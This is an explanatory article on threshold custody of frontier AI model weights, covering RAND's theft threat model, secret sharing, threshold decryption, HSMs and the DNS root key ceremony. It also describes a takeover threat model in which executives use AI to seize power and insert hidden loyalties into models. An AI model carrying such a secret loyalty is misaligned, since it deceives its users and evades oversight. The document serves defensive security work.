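# Multi-party and threshold custody of frontier model weights

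## What shared custody is meant to prevent

Shared custody of model weights requires several parties to agree before anyone can decrypt or move the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model or change it. The parties whose agreement counts are called keyholders, and the number of them needed to unlock the weights is the threshold, as in "three of five". Shared custody mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It is meant to prevent outsiders or insiders from stealing the weights, and to prevent the people in charge of the company from using them without anyone else being able to refuse.

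### Why a copy is worth stealing

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The example from here on is an invented lab whose model has one trillion weights at two bytes each. The file is therefore 2 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

Producing a frontier model's weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by researchers at the policy institute RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) put the cost of training frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by RAND's estimate. To run a stolen model, a thief needs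 only the weights, computers and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers). The RAND researchers considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought it might be possible to infer from them.

The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Some safeguards, such as trained refusal of dangerous requests, are part of the weights, and further training can remove them. Others, such as monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's interface, from open ones, which anybody can download, run, fine-tune or inspect. Theft makes a closed model open to the thief and to anyone the thief shares it with.

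Stealing model weights means copying a file, which leaves the original in place. The example lab's service would keep running, its customers would notice nothing, and the lab could not recall the copy even if it discovered the theft. Because a theft can go unnoticed, the record of past thefts is hard to interpret. The RAND researchers counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Mistral and Meta. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed remarked that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

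The size of the weights gives the defender some help. One interface in the RAND report lets researchers run their own code on the weights but returns only 400 kilobytes of output an hour. At that rate, the example lab's 2 terabytes would take about 570 years to leak. A version compressed to four bits per weight, which still performs decently, would take about 140 years. Encryption creates a second thing to steal, the data key that encrypts the weights. This key is typically 32 bytes long and would leak through the same interface in under a third of a second. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key. Shared custody is therefore in practice mostly custody of a key, and it has to deal with how easily a key can leak.

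### The thief

Most of the vocabulary for weight theft comes from the RAND report. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and frontier labs, listed 38 routes an attacker might use to reach the weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class, they defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it.

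| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Level meant to stop it | One thing the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random | SL1 | Basic encryption and a log of who opened the weights |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights on servers only, with keys in a key management system |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Few storage sites and a cap on how many people have access |
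| OC4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

The levels came into use as shorthand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that bases its security measures on the RAND recommendations. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but she stressed that no lab states this publicly. RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a compliance standard, and its own experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than the bottom. Some thought the SL3 measures would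 suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's researchers judged SL5 unachievable in 2024.

Insiders first appear in RAND's attacker classes at OC3, alongside crime syndicates. These insiders are people acting against their employer's wishes, such as a disgruntled engineer or an employee who has taken a bribe. Company leaders appear in the list of attacks mainly under "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of the executives help an outside party get at the weights, often for money. The experts gave an OC5 attacker a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding this way against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. The RAND classes don't cover an executive who acts without an outside client.

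### The leader who acts alone

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the help of people such as soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems come to surpass human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and political strategy, a small group, or one person, might be able to seize power without them. The three authors name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely to try.

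"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three factors that raise the risk of a small group using AI to seize power. The first is singular loyalty, where an institution openly builds its AI workforce to obey whoever is at the top. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users but works for somebody else. For example, a chief executive might order one generation of models to build a hidden allegiance into the next, and so on until the models reach the army. The third is that a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and the paper acknowledges broad disagreement about when, or whether, such AI will arrive.

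Of these factors, shared custody most directly addresses exclusive access, since a leader who needs three signatures to unlock a model cannot get access alone. It can also make it harder to build secret loyalties into a model, if the lock covers changes to the weights as well as copying. It does little against singular loyalties, because a company might follow all its proper procedures in deciding to build a very obedient model, and the keyholders would then be approving what looks like an ordinary release.

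The authors think the biggest threat comes from senior executives who have, or can demand, permissions that would let them access a model without guardrails or insert a secret loyalty. Security must therefore hold against "even the most senior insiders". The authors' suggested measures include multi-party permissions for models without guardrails and a digital fingerprint of the weights, taken right after training and kept in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has tampered with the weights.

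The paper raises the obvious objection that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup is probably powerful enough to switch off the safeguards first. It gives two main replies. The first is that some safeguards involve outside parties, such as a government with a contract, and a leader cannot cancel those alone. The second is that many people who would seize power if given an easy chance would not dismantle a working system to create one. The second reply is a guess about motives, and the paper offers no real evidence for it. The first is stronger, but only where an outside party actually holds something the leader needs.

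### How stopping the thief can help the leader

A standard defence against theft is to give fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, the RAND researchers would limit output-restricted access to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20. Some of their experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others called such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access leaves spies with fewer people to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

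Suppose the example lab adopts these limits. Twenty people can now copy the weights, and all of them work for the chief executive. A full copy needs approval from several people. The RAND rule requires at least one of them to be a senior executive, but it doesn't require anyone from outside the company. The leader has fewer people to persuade or replace than before, and fewer people could notice an odd training run. Davidson and his co-authors expect that the restrictions won't apply to the chief executive anyway, because a chief executive can demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability. They argue that coup risk is highest when only one actor can use a dangerous capability. A policy of cutting access eventually leads to that situation unless it sets a minimum number of people with access.

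At SL4, the lab would treat details of its weight security as sensitive and run some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. This secrecy would hinder spies, but it would also make it harder for employees to find out whether the head of the lab had quietly exempted himself from these controls.

The RAND levels address part of the problem. SL4 includes telling staff how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official. The special hardware at SL5 would stop any individual or group, including executives, from extracting the weights. But the RAND researchers note that such hardware does not protect against abuse of the legitimate interface, and a chief executive can get access to that interface. They also addressed their measures to the AI companies themselves, so the leaders who adopt a rule can usually repeal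 it.

A lab with forty untracked copies of its weights cannot put any of them under shared custody, so it has to centralise storage first, whichever adversary it is worried about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for keeping weights in a small number of places, on the condition that another party can verify that the security holds against insiders. Shared custody goes further by giving the other party a say in whether the weights can be accessed.

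### What the lock has to cover

Weights can be at rest, in transit or in use, and a protection that works in one state may not work in another. At rest, they are encrypted in storage, usually as checkpoints, which are copies saved during or after training. Withholding the data key from everyone is enough to protect them in this state. In transit, they move between machines or buildings. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) forbids direct network links between the isolated zones that hold weights at different sites, and requires large transfers to be made on encrypted physical media. In use, the weights must be readable somewhere inside the machine, because the processors have to multiply the weights themselves. Since a popular model runs around the clock on many machines, custody that covers only storage would mainly protect backups.

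A custody scheme also has to specify which acts need the keyholders' consent. The four possible acts are copying, running, altering and deleting the weights.

A thief wants to copy the weights, because having a copy on their own computers lets them do everything else, including running the model without monitoring and altering it. A leader whose organization already holds the weights may never need a copy. They could gain exclusive access by running the model without monitoring, or give it a secret loyalty by altering it. A scheme that controls only copying could therefore protect very well against theft but do almost nothing to stop the leader.

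Deletion is an easily overlooked risk. A leader might want to destroy a version of the model that an auditor has asked to examine. If the weights are encrypted, destroying every copy of the data key makes all the encrypted copies useless at once. The RAND researchers accept that danger at SL5, where they rule out any means of recovering a lost key. A custody agreement has to state whether keyholders can block deletion or order it. The choice depends on which is the greater worry, wrongful deletion or being unable to delete the weights.

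### The example lab and its keyholders

The example lab has five keyholders, any three of whom can unlock the model:

- the lab's head of security
- an independent member of its board of directors
- a trustee of a body that oversees the company's mission
- an outside auditor
- a public body

Any three of the five keyholders can open the lock, so a thief who corrupts only one or two cannot. A chief executive has an advantage over the thief because the head of security is an employee, but still needs two more keyholders. Even after winning over the independent director, the executive must persuade the trustee, the auditor or the public body. This protection assumes that the five are as independent as their titles suggest, that the lock covers running and altering the weights as well as copying them, and that the chief executive cannot replace the keyholders or the lock.

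No frontier developer has publicly described using shared custody to guard against its own leadership. One could be doing so unannounced, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their weight security private. The published rules don't provide this protection. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, for example, an engineer who wants access to a critical system must ask a coworker who answers to the same management.

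## Splitting a key so that several parties must agree

The example lab could enforce its three-of-five rule with secret sharing, which divides the key into five pieces, called shares, so that any three are enough to rebuild the key and any two reveal nothing about it. A program that counts approvals and then releases the key would be weaker, because anyone who controlled it could skip the counting.

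### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. The example lab would need only 10 padlocks and six keys per keyholder, which is manageable, but the numbers grow exponentially as people join.

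Shamir used a curve instead of locks. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The person splitting the secret, called the dealer, chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, then gives each keyholder one other point on it. Any three keyholders can reconstruct the parabola and read off the secret.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the secret be 11. (A real 32-byte key is a number of up to 78 digits.) All sums are modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and 18 becomes 1. The dealer draws two random coefficients, 4 and 3, and writes down

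f(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17)

Each keyholder receives the value of f at their own number.

| Keyholder | x | 11 + 4x + 3x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Independent director | 2 | 31 | 14 |
| Trustee | 3 | 50 | 16 |
| Auditor | 4 | 75 | 7 |
| Public body | 5 | 106 | 4 |

Suppose the head of security, the director and the auditor want to open the lock. They use interpolation, which recovers a curve from points on it. Since they only need its height at x = 0, they can multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights depend only on which keyholders have turned up. For keyholder i, the weight is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two participants j:

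- Head of security: 2/1 × 4/3 = 8/3, which is 14 modulo 17
- Director: 1/(−1) × 4/2 = −2, which is 15
- Auditor: 1/(−3) × 2/(−2) = 1/3, which is 6

Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6 here, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The sum 14 × 1 + 15 × 14 + 6 × 7 is 266, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17, so the secret is 11.

Suppose a thief has only the first two shares. Writing y for the auditor's missing share, the same sum gives a secret of 3 + 6y, which takes every value from 0 to 16 exactly once as y runs from 0 to 16. For example, the curve 6 + 3x + 9x² passes through both stolen points and has the secret 6. Because the dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power will help the thief choose between them. If the dealer had excluded zero as an x² coefficient,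 the thief could rule out the secret 5, because its curve is 5 + 13x.

A real system uses a prime larger than any possible key, so each share is about as long as the key. Shamir recommended making the number of shares one less than twice the threshold, as in a three-of-five scheme. The lab can then lose any two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three still learns nothing about it.

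### Why split the key and not the file

In principle the lab could apply Shamir's scheme directly to the weights, cutting the file into numbers and splitting each one into shares, but the shares would be large. A scheme with this kind of absolute secrecy needs shares at least as large as the secret, so five keyholders would store 2 terabytes each, 10 in total, and every unlocking would require combining 6 terabytes.

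The usual solution is envelope encryption, which encrypts the file with a short data key and then encrypts the data key with another key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes a typical process. A program generates a data key on the machine that holds the data and encrypts the data with it. A central key service then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the service, and the program stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted data. To decrypt the data, the program sends the wrapped key to the service and receives the plain data key. Google's service accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request, so a data key fits in one request, while encrypting the example lab's weights directly with the service would take about 30 million.

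The lab can split either the data key or the wrapping key. Splitting the wrapping key is more convenient for a lab with many checkpoints, because Google Cloud recommends a new data key for every write, and one wrapping key can encrypt all of those data keys. It is also riskier, because once the keyholders reassemble the wrapping key to open one checkpoint, anyone who sees it can open every other checkpoint it protects.

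The lab must also decide where to keep the encrypted file. *Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) shows how to spread it among the keyholders too, using an example with five servers and a threshold of three. The dealer encrypts the file, encodes the result as five fragments, any three of which can rebuild it, and uses Shamir's scheme to split only the key. Each fragment is a third the size of the file.

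| Arrangement | Each keyholder stores | Total for the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares of the whole file | 2 TB | 10 TB |
| Encrypt, disperse, share the key (Krawczyk) | 0.67 TB and 32 bytes | 3.3 TB |
| Encrypt, keep one copy at the lab, share the key | 32 bytes | 2 TB and 160 bytes |

Dispersal takes 1.3 terabytes more storage than a single encrypted copy at the lab, but it prevents the lab's leadership from making the keyholders' shares useless by deleting that copy, since any three outside fragments would rebuild it. I expect most labs would prefer ordinary backups, but the parties to a custody agreement meant to preserve evidence have a reason to want the fragments.

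Both space-saving arrangements give up Shamir's absolute secrecy for the file, because a thief with the encrypted weights could read them by breaking the cipher. Krawczyk did not consider this a practical limitation, and the large majority of stored secrets already depend on a cipher remaining unbroken. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira, 2025) shortens the shares further by using part of the encrypted file as the randomness that hides the key. For a 1,024-bit secret with a threshold of two, its shares are 640 bits long, compared with 768 for Krawczyk's scheme and 1,024 for Shamir's. For the example lab, it would save about 21 bytes per keyholder over Krawczyk's scheme.

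### When the dealer or a keyholder cheats

Shamir's scheme assumes a dealer who splits the key correctly and then deletes it. At the example lab, the dealer would probably be a machine that the company's own staff run. A faulty or dishonest dealer could hand out shares that don't lie on one curve. Different quorums would then compute different keys, and the keyholders might not notice until they needed the weights.

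Verifiable secret sharing lets each keyholder check their share without revealing it. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes Feldman's version. The dealer raises a fixed public number to the power of each coefficient of the polynomial used to generate the shares, then publishes the results. These powers are easy to compute, but recovering the exponents from them is infeasible when the numbers are large enough.

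The running example can use 8 as the public number, with results taken modulo 103, because the powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8¹¹ = 23, 8⁴ = 79 and 8³ = 100. The director, who is keyholder 2 and received the share 14, computes 8¹⁴ and gets 34, then computes 23 × 79² × 100⁴ from the published numbers and also gets 34. The results match because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, so the second calculation equals 8 to the power of f(2). If the dealer had sent 13 instead, the first calculation would have given 30.

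Feldman's published numbers expose a little about the secret, such as its last binary digit. Herzberg and his co-authors point to a variant by Pedersen that exposes nothing about it.

The same check catches a keyholder who submits a false share during unlocking. In plain Shamir sharing, if the auditor submits 8 instead of 7, the three keyholders compute a secret of 0, which is the wrong key, and the other two can't tell whose share was false. The auditor, who has now seen their shares, can compute the real key alone.

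A less demanding check can be done after the key has been rebuilt. *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG* (Malkhi and Szalachowski, 2022) uses one in a scheme that hides cryptocurrency transactions until a network has fixed their order. Participants rebuild the key, regenerate all the shares and compare them with a fingerprint that the dealer certified at the start. If they don't match, the participants discard the transaction. This works for a payment, which the sender can submit again, but it is a poor fit for a model's only key, because the custodians would not learn that the key was unrecoverable until they tried to rebuild it.

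A more serious gap in verifiable sharing is that it cannot show that the dealer has deleted the key. An executive who controls the dealing machine could keep a copy and use it without the keyholders. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of the five keyholders picks a random number and splits it among all five with Shamir's scheme. Each then adds up the five shares they have received, and the sums are shares of the total, which serves as the key. If the numbers were 3, 9, 16, 2 and 15, the total would be 45, or 11 modulo 17, but nobody would have computed it. Any three keyholders could find the total by pooling their shares, but no keyholder learns it just from taking part.

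The setup in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) works this way. Participants must commit to their random numbers before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can adjust a contribution after seeing the others. In *Thetacrypt*, Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues (2025) judge distributed generation more secure than a trusted dealer but arguably more complex. I think the complexity is hard to avoid for a lock meant partly to constrain the company's own leadership, because a dealer who works for the chief executive undermines the arrangement from the start.

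### The moment when the key is whole

Shamir imagined a company's executives putting three magnetic cards into a device, which would assemble a temporary copy of the key, use it and destroy it. Someone who had tampered with the device could keep the copy. Threshold decryption avoids assembling the key, because each keyholder uses their share separately and hands over only the result.

The ElGamal system, a standard form of public-key encryption, shows how. It has a private key s, which the keyholders share, and a public key h = gˢ, which anyone may know. To wrap a data key m, the lab picks a random number r and stores two values, c₁ = gʳ and c₂ = m × hʳ. Keyholder i, whose share of s is sᵢ, raises c₁ to the power of sᵢ and returns the answer, dᵢ. If keyholders 1, 2 and 4 respond, and w₁, w₂ and w₄ are their interpolation weights, then

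m = c₂ ÷ (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × d₄^w₄)

The bracket equals c₁ˢ because the exponents add up to s, as the shares did in Shamir's scheme. c₁ˢ in turn equals hʳ, the factor that hid m.

With the earlier numbers, s is 11, g is 8 and h is 23. Let the data key be 61 and r be 5. The lab stores 14 and 81. The head of security, director and auditor return 14, 64 and 8. Raising these three values to the weights 14, 15 and 6 and multiplying the results gives 79 modulo 103. Dividing 81 by 79 modulo 103 then gives 61, the data key. None of these steps reconstructs the private key, 11.

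This solves the problem with the wrapping key, because opening one checkpoint no longer opens the others. The keyholders unwrap only that checkpoint's data key, and the private key stays split. They can also check which checkpoint they are being asked to unwrap before they respond. Malkhi and Szalachowski put threshold decryption at about 3.5 milliseconds with a threshold of six out of sixteen. They considered that too slow for a busy cryptocurrency network, but the delay would be negligible for a lab that unlocks its weights a few times a week.

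The data key, however, comes out whole on whichever machine does the final division. The keyholders could avoid this by running the file cipher jointly, with the data key split throughout. AES, the usual cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the example lab would need around 125 billion joint computations. Even then, the readable weights would end up on some machine. It is more practical to choose carefully which machine receives the data key and to limit what its operators can do.

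### Slow theft

If a key protects a model for five years, a thief has five years to collect three shares. The thief might bribe someone at the auditor in the first year, hack the trustee in the third and find the director's backup in the fifth. Shamir had already suggested defending against this by occasionally replacing the curve with a new one that has the same secret.

Herzberg and colleagues worked out how keyholders can replace their shares without rebuilding the secret. Each keyholder draws a random curve that equals zero at x = 0 and secretly sends every other keyholder the curve's value at that keyholder's number. Everyone adds the values they receive to their share and erases the old share. Because all the added curves are zero at x = 0, the secret doesn't change.

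If the added curves sum to x + 2x², the example shares change from 1, 14, 16, 7 and 4 to 4, 7, 3, 9 and 8. A thief who stole the first two shares before the refresh and the auditor's new share after it would compute 14 × 1 + 15 × 14 + 6 × 9 = 278, which is 6 modulo 17, while the secret is still 11. The thief needs three shares from the same period, so weekly refreshes would require three successful thefts in one week.

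The guarantee holds only if keyholders erase their old shares, including backups. Anyone whose machine is compromised during a refresh counts as compromised in the periods before and after it. A keyholder who contributed a curve with a non-zero starting value would change the secret and lock everyone out, so participants need Feldman's check or something similar at every refresh. The original protocol also relies on a shared clock and a reliable broadcast channel. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, removed the need for synchronised machines, which helps against an attacker who delays messages. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing refresh schemes and proposed repairs, so a lab should be wary of copying a protocol from an old paper.

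Refreshing the shares also helps when keyholders leave, because a former auditor's old share doesn't combine with the new ones. But refreshing doesn't change the secret, so three former keyholders who all kept shares from the same period could still rebuild it and use it. If the lab has reason to fear that, it has to replace the secret and wrap the data keys again. Someone needs the authority to order a refresh or a replacement, and an executive who held that authority alone could abuse it.

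### Keyholders who don't count equally

The example lab might not want every set of three keyholders to be able to open the lock. Cryptographers use the term "access structure" for the full list of sets that can open it. The simplest way to favour some keyholders is to give them more shares. In Shamir's illustration, with a threshold of three, ordinary executives have one share each, vice-presidents two and the president three. The president can then act alone, which would defeat the purpose of splitting a key that protects model weights.

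Giving some keyholders more shares than others cannot express every sensible rule. Suppose the lab wants approval from at least one of its two company keyholders (the head of security and the director) and at least two of the three outside ones. The scheme must then block both company keyholders acting with a single outsider, and all three outsiders acting without the company. No allocation of shares can do this, because blocking the first group requires an outsider's approval to count for more than a company keyholder's, while blocking the second requires it to count for less.

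Splitting the secret in two stages works. The dealer writes 11 as 5 + 6, choosing the 5 at random, and gives the 5 to each of the two company keyholders. The dealer then splits the 6 among the three outsiders with a two-of-three Shamir scheme. If all three outsiders collude, they learn the 6, but the other part could still be any number from 0 to 16, so they learn nothing about the secret. The same method extends to any rule of the form "at least so many from each group".

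| Who approves | Plain three of five | One from the company, two from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One company keyholder, two outsiders | Opens | Opens |
| Two company keyholders, one outsider | Opens | Stays locked |
| Three outsiders | Opens | Stays locked |

The group rule protects better against a chief executive who has won over both company keyholders, since under plain three of five that executive needs only one outsider. But it's more fragile. Plain three of five survives the loss of any two shares, while under the group rule, losing both company shares or any two of the outsiders' shares would lock the weights permanently. Those combinations make up four of the ten possible pairs. The group rule also gives the company a veto, since nobody can unlock the weights if both its keyholders refuse. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lab expects outsiders to do with the weights.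 For example, the company could block an auditor who might need access to examine a suspicious checkpoint.

### Standards and available systems

Most of the mathematics above is more than thirty years old, but official standards for using split keys are still some way off. NIST, the US agency that standardised AES, has been working towards them since at least 2019, when it says it published its first report on threshold cryptography. In January 2026 it issued a formal request for designs, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The request covers schemes in which several parties perform a cryptographic operation "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". It is meant to collect reference material for public analysis, which may lead to recommendations, but a submitted scheme does not become a standard.

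Teams had to present a preview before submitting a full package, and NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds in 2026. It had not yet confirmed the package deadlines. About forty of the previews include digital signatures. Seven include public-key encryption, the kind of operation that unwraps a data key, and three include ordinary ciphers such as AES. The list also includes distributed key generation and verifiable sharing.

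The heavy interest in signatures probably reflects demand from cryptocurrency firms, which use split keys to guard wallets. A wallet's key stays split and signs one transaction at a time, so the keyholders decide on each transaction. Borrowing these tools for model weights would not give keyholders the same repeated control, because unlocking a model produces a readable file, and anyone who copies it can use it without asking them again.

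A sufficiently large quantum computer would break ElGamal, so a thief could copy the encrypted weights and wrapped data key now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Shamir's scheme avoids this risk because its security doesn't depend on a calculation being hard. Several of the NIST previews propose threshold decryption schemes meant to resist quantum attack, but these are new and have had little public scrutiny. This risk may matter less for a frontier model than for, say, medical records, because the model's weights could be obsolete by then.

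A lab that wants to experiment can use *Thetacrypt*, a library of six threshold schemes for encryption, signatures and random numbers. Barbaraci and colleagues built it partly because firms kept writing their own implementations, and a minor mistake in cryptographic code can ruin the security of everything that depends on it. Their tests showed that network delays mostly determine speed in larger groups, while the choice of scheme matters most in small ones, including a group of five keyholders.

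Many custody systems keep a master key in one secure device, which releases it after counting enough signed approvals. A thief who steals enough approvers' signing keys can therefore obtain the master key. Porechna's design would also require a one-time code that the approvers compute from secret shares stored separately from their signing keys, so stolen signing keys alone would not release the master key. The device would hold the whole master key, so the lab would still rely on the device. The design is a proposal from one company, EternaX Labs, and deserves independent review before anyone uses it to protect a frontier model.

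### Copies outside the lock

All these methods control access only to files encrypted with the key. Weights start out unencrypted, because training produces them in the memory of the lab's own machines. A training engineer might save a checkpoint to an ordinary disk before anyone creates the data key, or a debugging tool might write part of the memory to a log. Refreshing the shares or destroying the key does not affect these unencrypted copies.

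Weights are also readable while in use, which gives the chief executive of the example lab a way to bypass the keyholders. If an administrator who reports to the chief executive can read the memory of the servers that run the model, the two of them can copy the model without obtaining any of the five key shares.

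## Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

An administrator who can read a server's memory can read any key that passes through it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and keeps them out of the server's memory. It uses the keys only under set rules, which can require several keyholders to log in first. Whoever sets up the device could keep a copy of the key or choose a looser rule, so careful organisations set it up at a key ceremony, a scripted procedure carried out in front of witnesses.

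### The life of a key in an HSM

At the example lab, an HSM would hold the wrapping key and unwrap data keys on request. It would create the wrapping key internally with its own random number generator, so no person would see the key. If somebody drills into the case, a good device erases its keys.

One of the best documented keys kept in an HSM protects the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a computer can check that nobody altered an answer in transit. These signatures trace back to a single root key, which the nonprofit ICANN manages through its IANA service.

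IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) covers the root key from generation to destruction. Staff generate the key inside an HSM at a planned ceremony and may export it only in encrypted form, for backup and for copying to a second site. The key cannot go into service until the copies have arrived. If anyone loses track of a copy in transit, staff must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Once a new key has replaced it, staff wait 30 days and then destroy the old one at each site's next ceremony, keeping no archive copy.

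Before destroying an old wrapping key, the example lab would also have to wrap its data keys again under the new one, or it would lose the checkpoints that depend on them.

### How the device counts keyholders

Many HSMs can require several people to log in, each with a smart card or USB token. Manufacturers call this M-of-N authentication. Using the DNS root key requires three of seven cards. The cardholders, called crypto officers, insert their cards one at a time and enter a PIN if the device requires one. IANA sets the PIN to 11223344 on every smart card and publishes it, so the protection comes entirely from having the cards.

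The owner usually decides which commands need a quorum. The important ones are using a key, creating or deleting one, exporting a backup, adding users and installing firmware (the device's internal software). If a lab required a quorum only for using a key, an administrator could restore a backup onto another device with looser rules.

The protection a quorum gives also depends on whether it approves each command or only the login. At the DNS root, three cards activate the HSM, which then accepts commands from the attached laptop until someone deactivates it. The officers therefore have to stay while it is active. The same quorum of three is enough to create, use or delete a root key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

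Unlike secret sharing, where no whole key exists until a quorum assembles it, an HSM quorum keeps the whole key in one device whose firmware counts approvals. A thief who defeats the device doesn't need any cards. Some HSMs reduce this risk by putting shares of an encryption key on the cards, so that a stolen, switched-off device cannot decrypt its own contents. These HSMs still hold the whole key while using it.

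An HSM quorum therefore has silent parties who don't appear in the three-of-five rule:

- The maker could build in a weak random number generator, which would make the keys guessable.
- Whoever signs the firmware, usually also the maker, could issue an update that skips the counting.
- The device's administrator may be able to reset it or issue replacement cards.

Independent laboratories test HSMs against a US government standard, FIPS 140, and IANA requires one of the standard's higher levels. Testing catches many mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a deliberate, well-hidden back door.

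An HSM maker can also disrupt custody by leaving the market. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts how IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because its HSMs had reached the end of their support and the key would have outlived them. IANA moved to another vendor and generated a replacement key in 2024. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) cites a study that stressed diversity in HSM support.

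Buying from two makers protects the lab if one of them drops a product, but if each device holds the whole key, a dishonest maker could still leak it. The lab could instead put different shares of the wrapping key in devices from different makers and use threshold decryption, which never assembles the key. In 2008 the US government considered a similar design for the internet's DNS root key. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram of one option, shows several operators, each holding a share of the root key itself. The system that ICANN adopted keeps the key whole inside HSMs and uses secret sharing only for the backup.

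### The root signing ceremony

The root HSMs have no network connection, so people have to gather around one whenever they need new signatures, as NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains. Verisign signs the root records with its own working keys, and at each ceremony the root key is used to sign those working keys for the next quarter.

Ceremonies take place in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Either site can run them alone, so a fire or earthquake at one would not end the service. Each site has its own seven crypto officers. The founding proposal from ICANN (2010) barred anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce from the role, so none of the three can fill the quorum with its own people.

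IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists two aims for the ceremony held in El Segundo on 12 August 2026: signing Verisign's key for the last quarter of the year and destroying two old HSMs. A signing ceremony goes roughly as follows.

A ceremony administrator performs the steps in a script, and an internal witness checks them and records any departure from the script. A second pair stays in the ceremony room while the first pair enters the adjoining safe room, so nobody is alone in either. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also recommends having a fourth crypto officer present in case one of the three can't take part. In a demonstration script from ICANN (2012), each step has spaces for initials and a time, and everyone uses the same wall clock, which makes it harder to insert an unrecorded step later.

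Two safe controllers then open two safes, one holding the HSMs and the other the cards. No controller may serve both safes, which stops one employee from collecting a device and the cards that activate it. Each card is in a deposit box that opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's key. The equipment and cards are kept in numbered tamper-evident bags, which should reveal whether anyone has handled the contents since the last ceremony.

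Next, the administrator starts a laptop from a disc. IANA publishes the disc's contents and their fingerprint, a short number that would change if anybody altered the software. Three officers' cards activate the HSM. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the administrator then connects a USB drive with Verisign's request, and the signing program validates the request and displays the keys it will sign. A Verisign representative can read out the request's fingerprint, or the program can trace the request back to the previous one. Without this check, an attacker could swap in a different key and have the officers unknowingly approve it.

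After signing, the staff deactivate the HSM, preferably with different cards from those they used to activate it, which tests more of the cards. They seal everything in new bags and return it to the safes. IANA broadcasts ceremonies live and later publishes the annotated script, the logs and the camera footage. An outside auditor also attends, and IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions.

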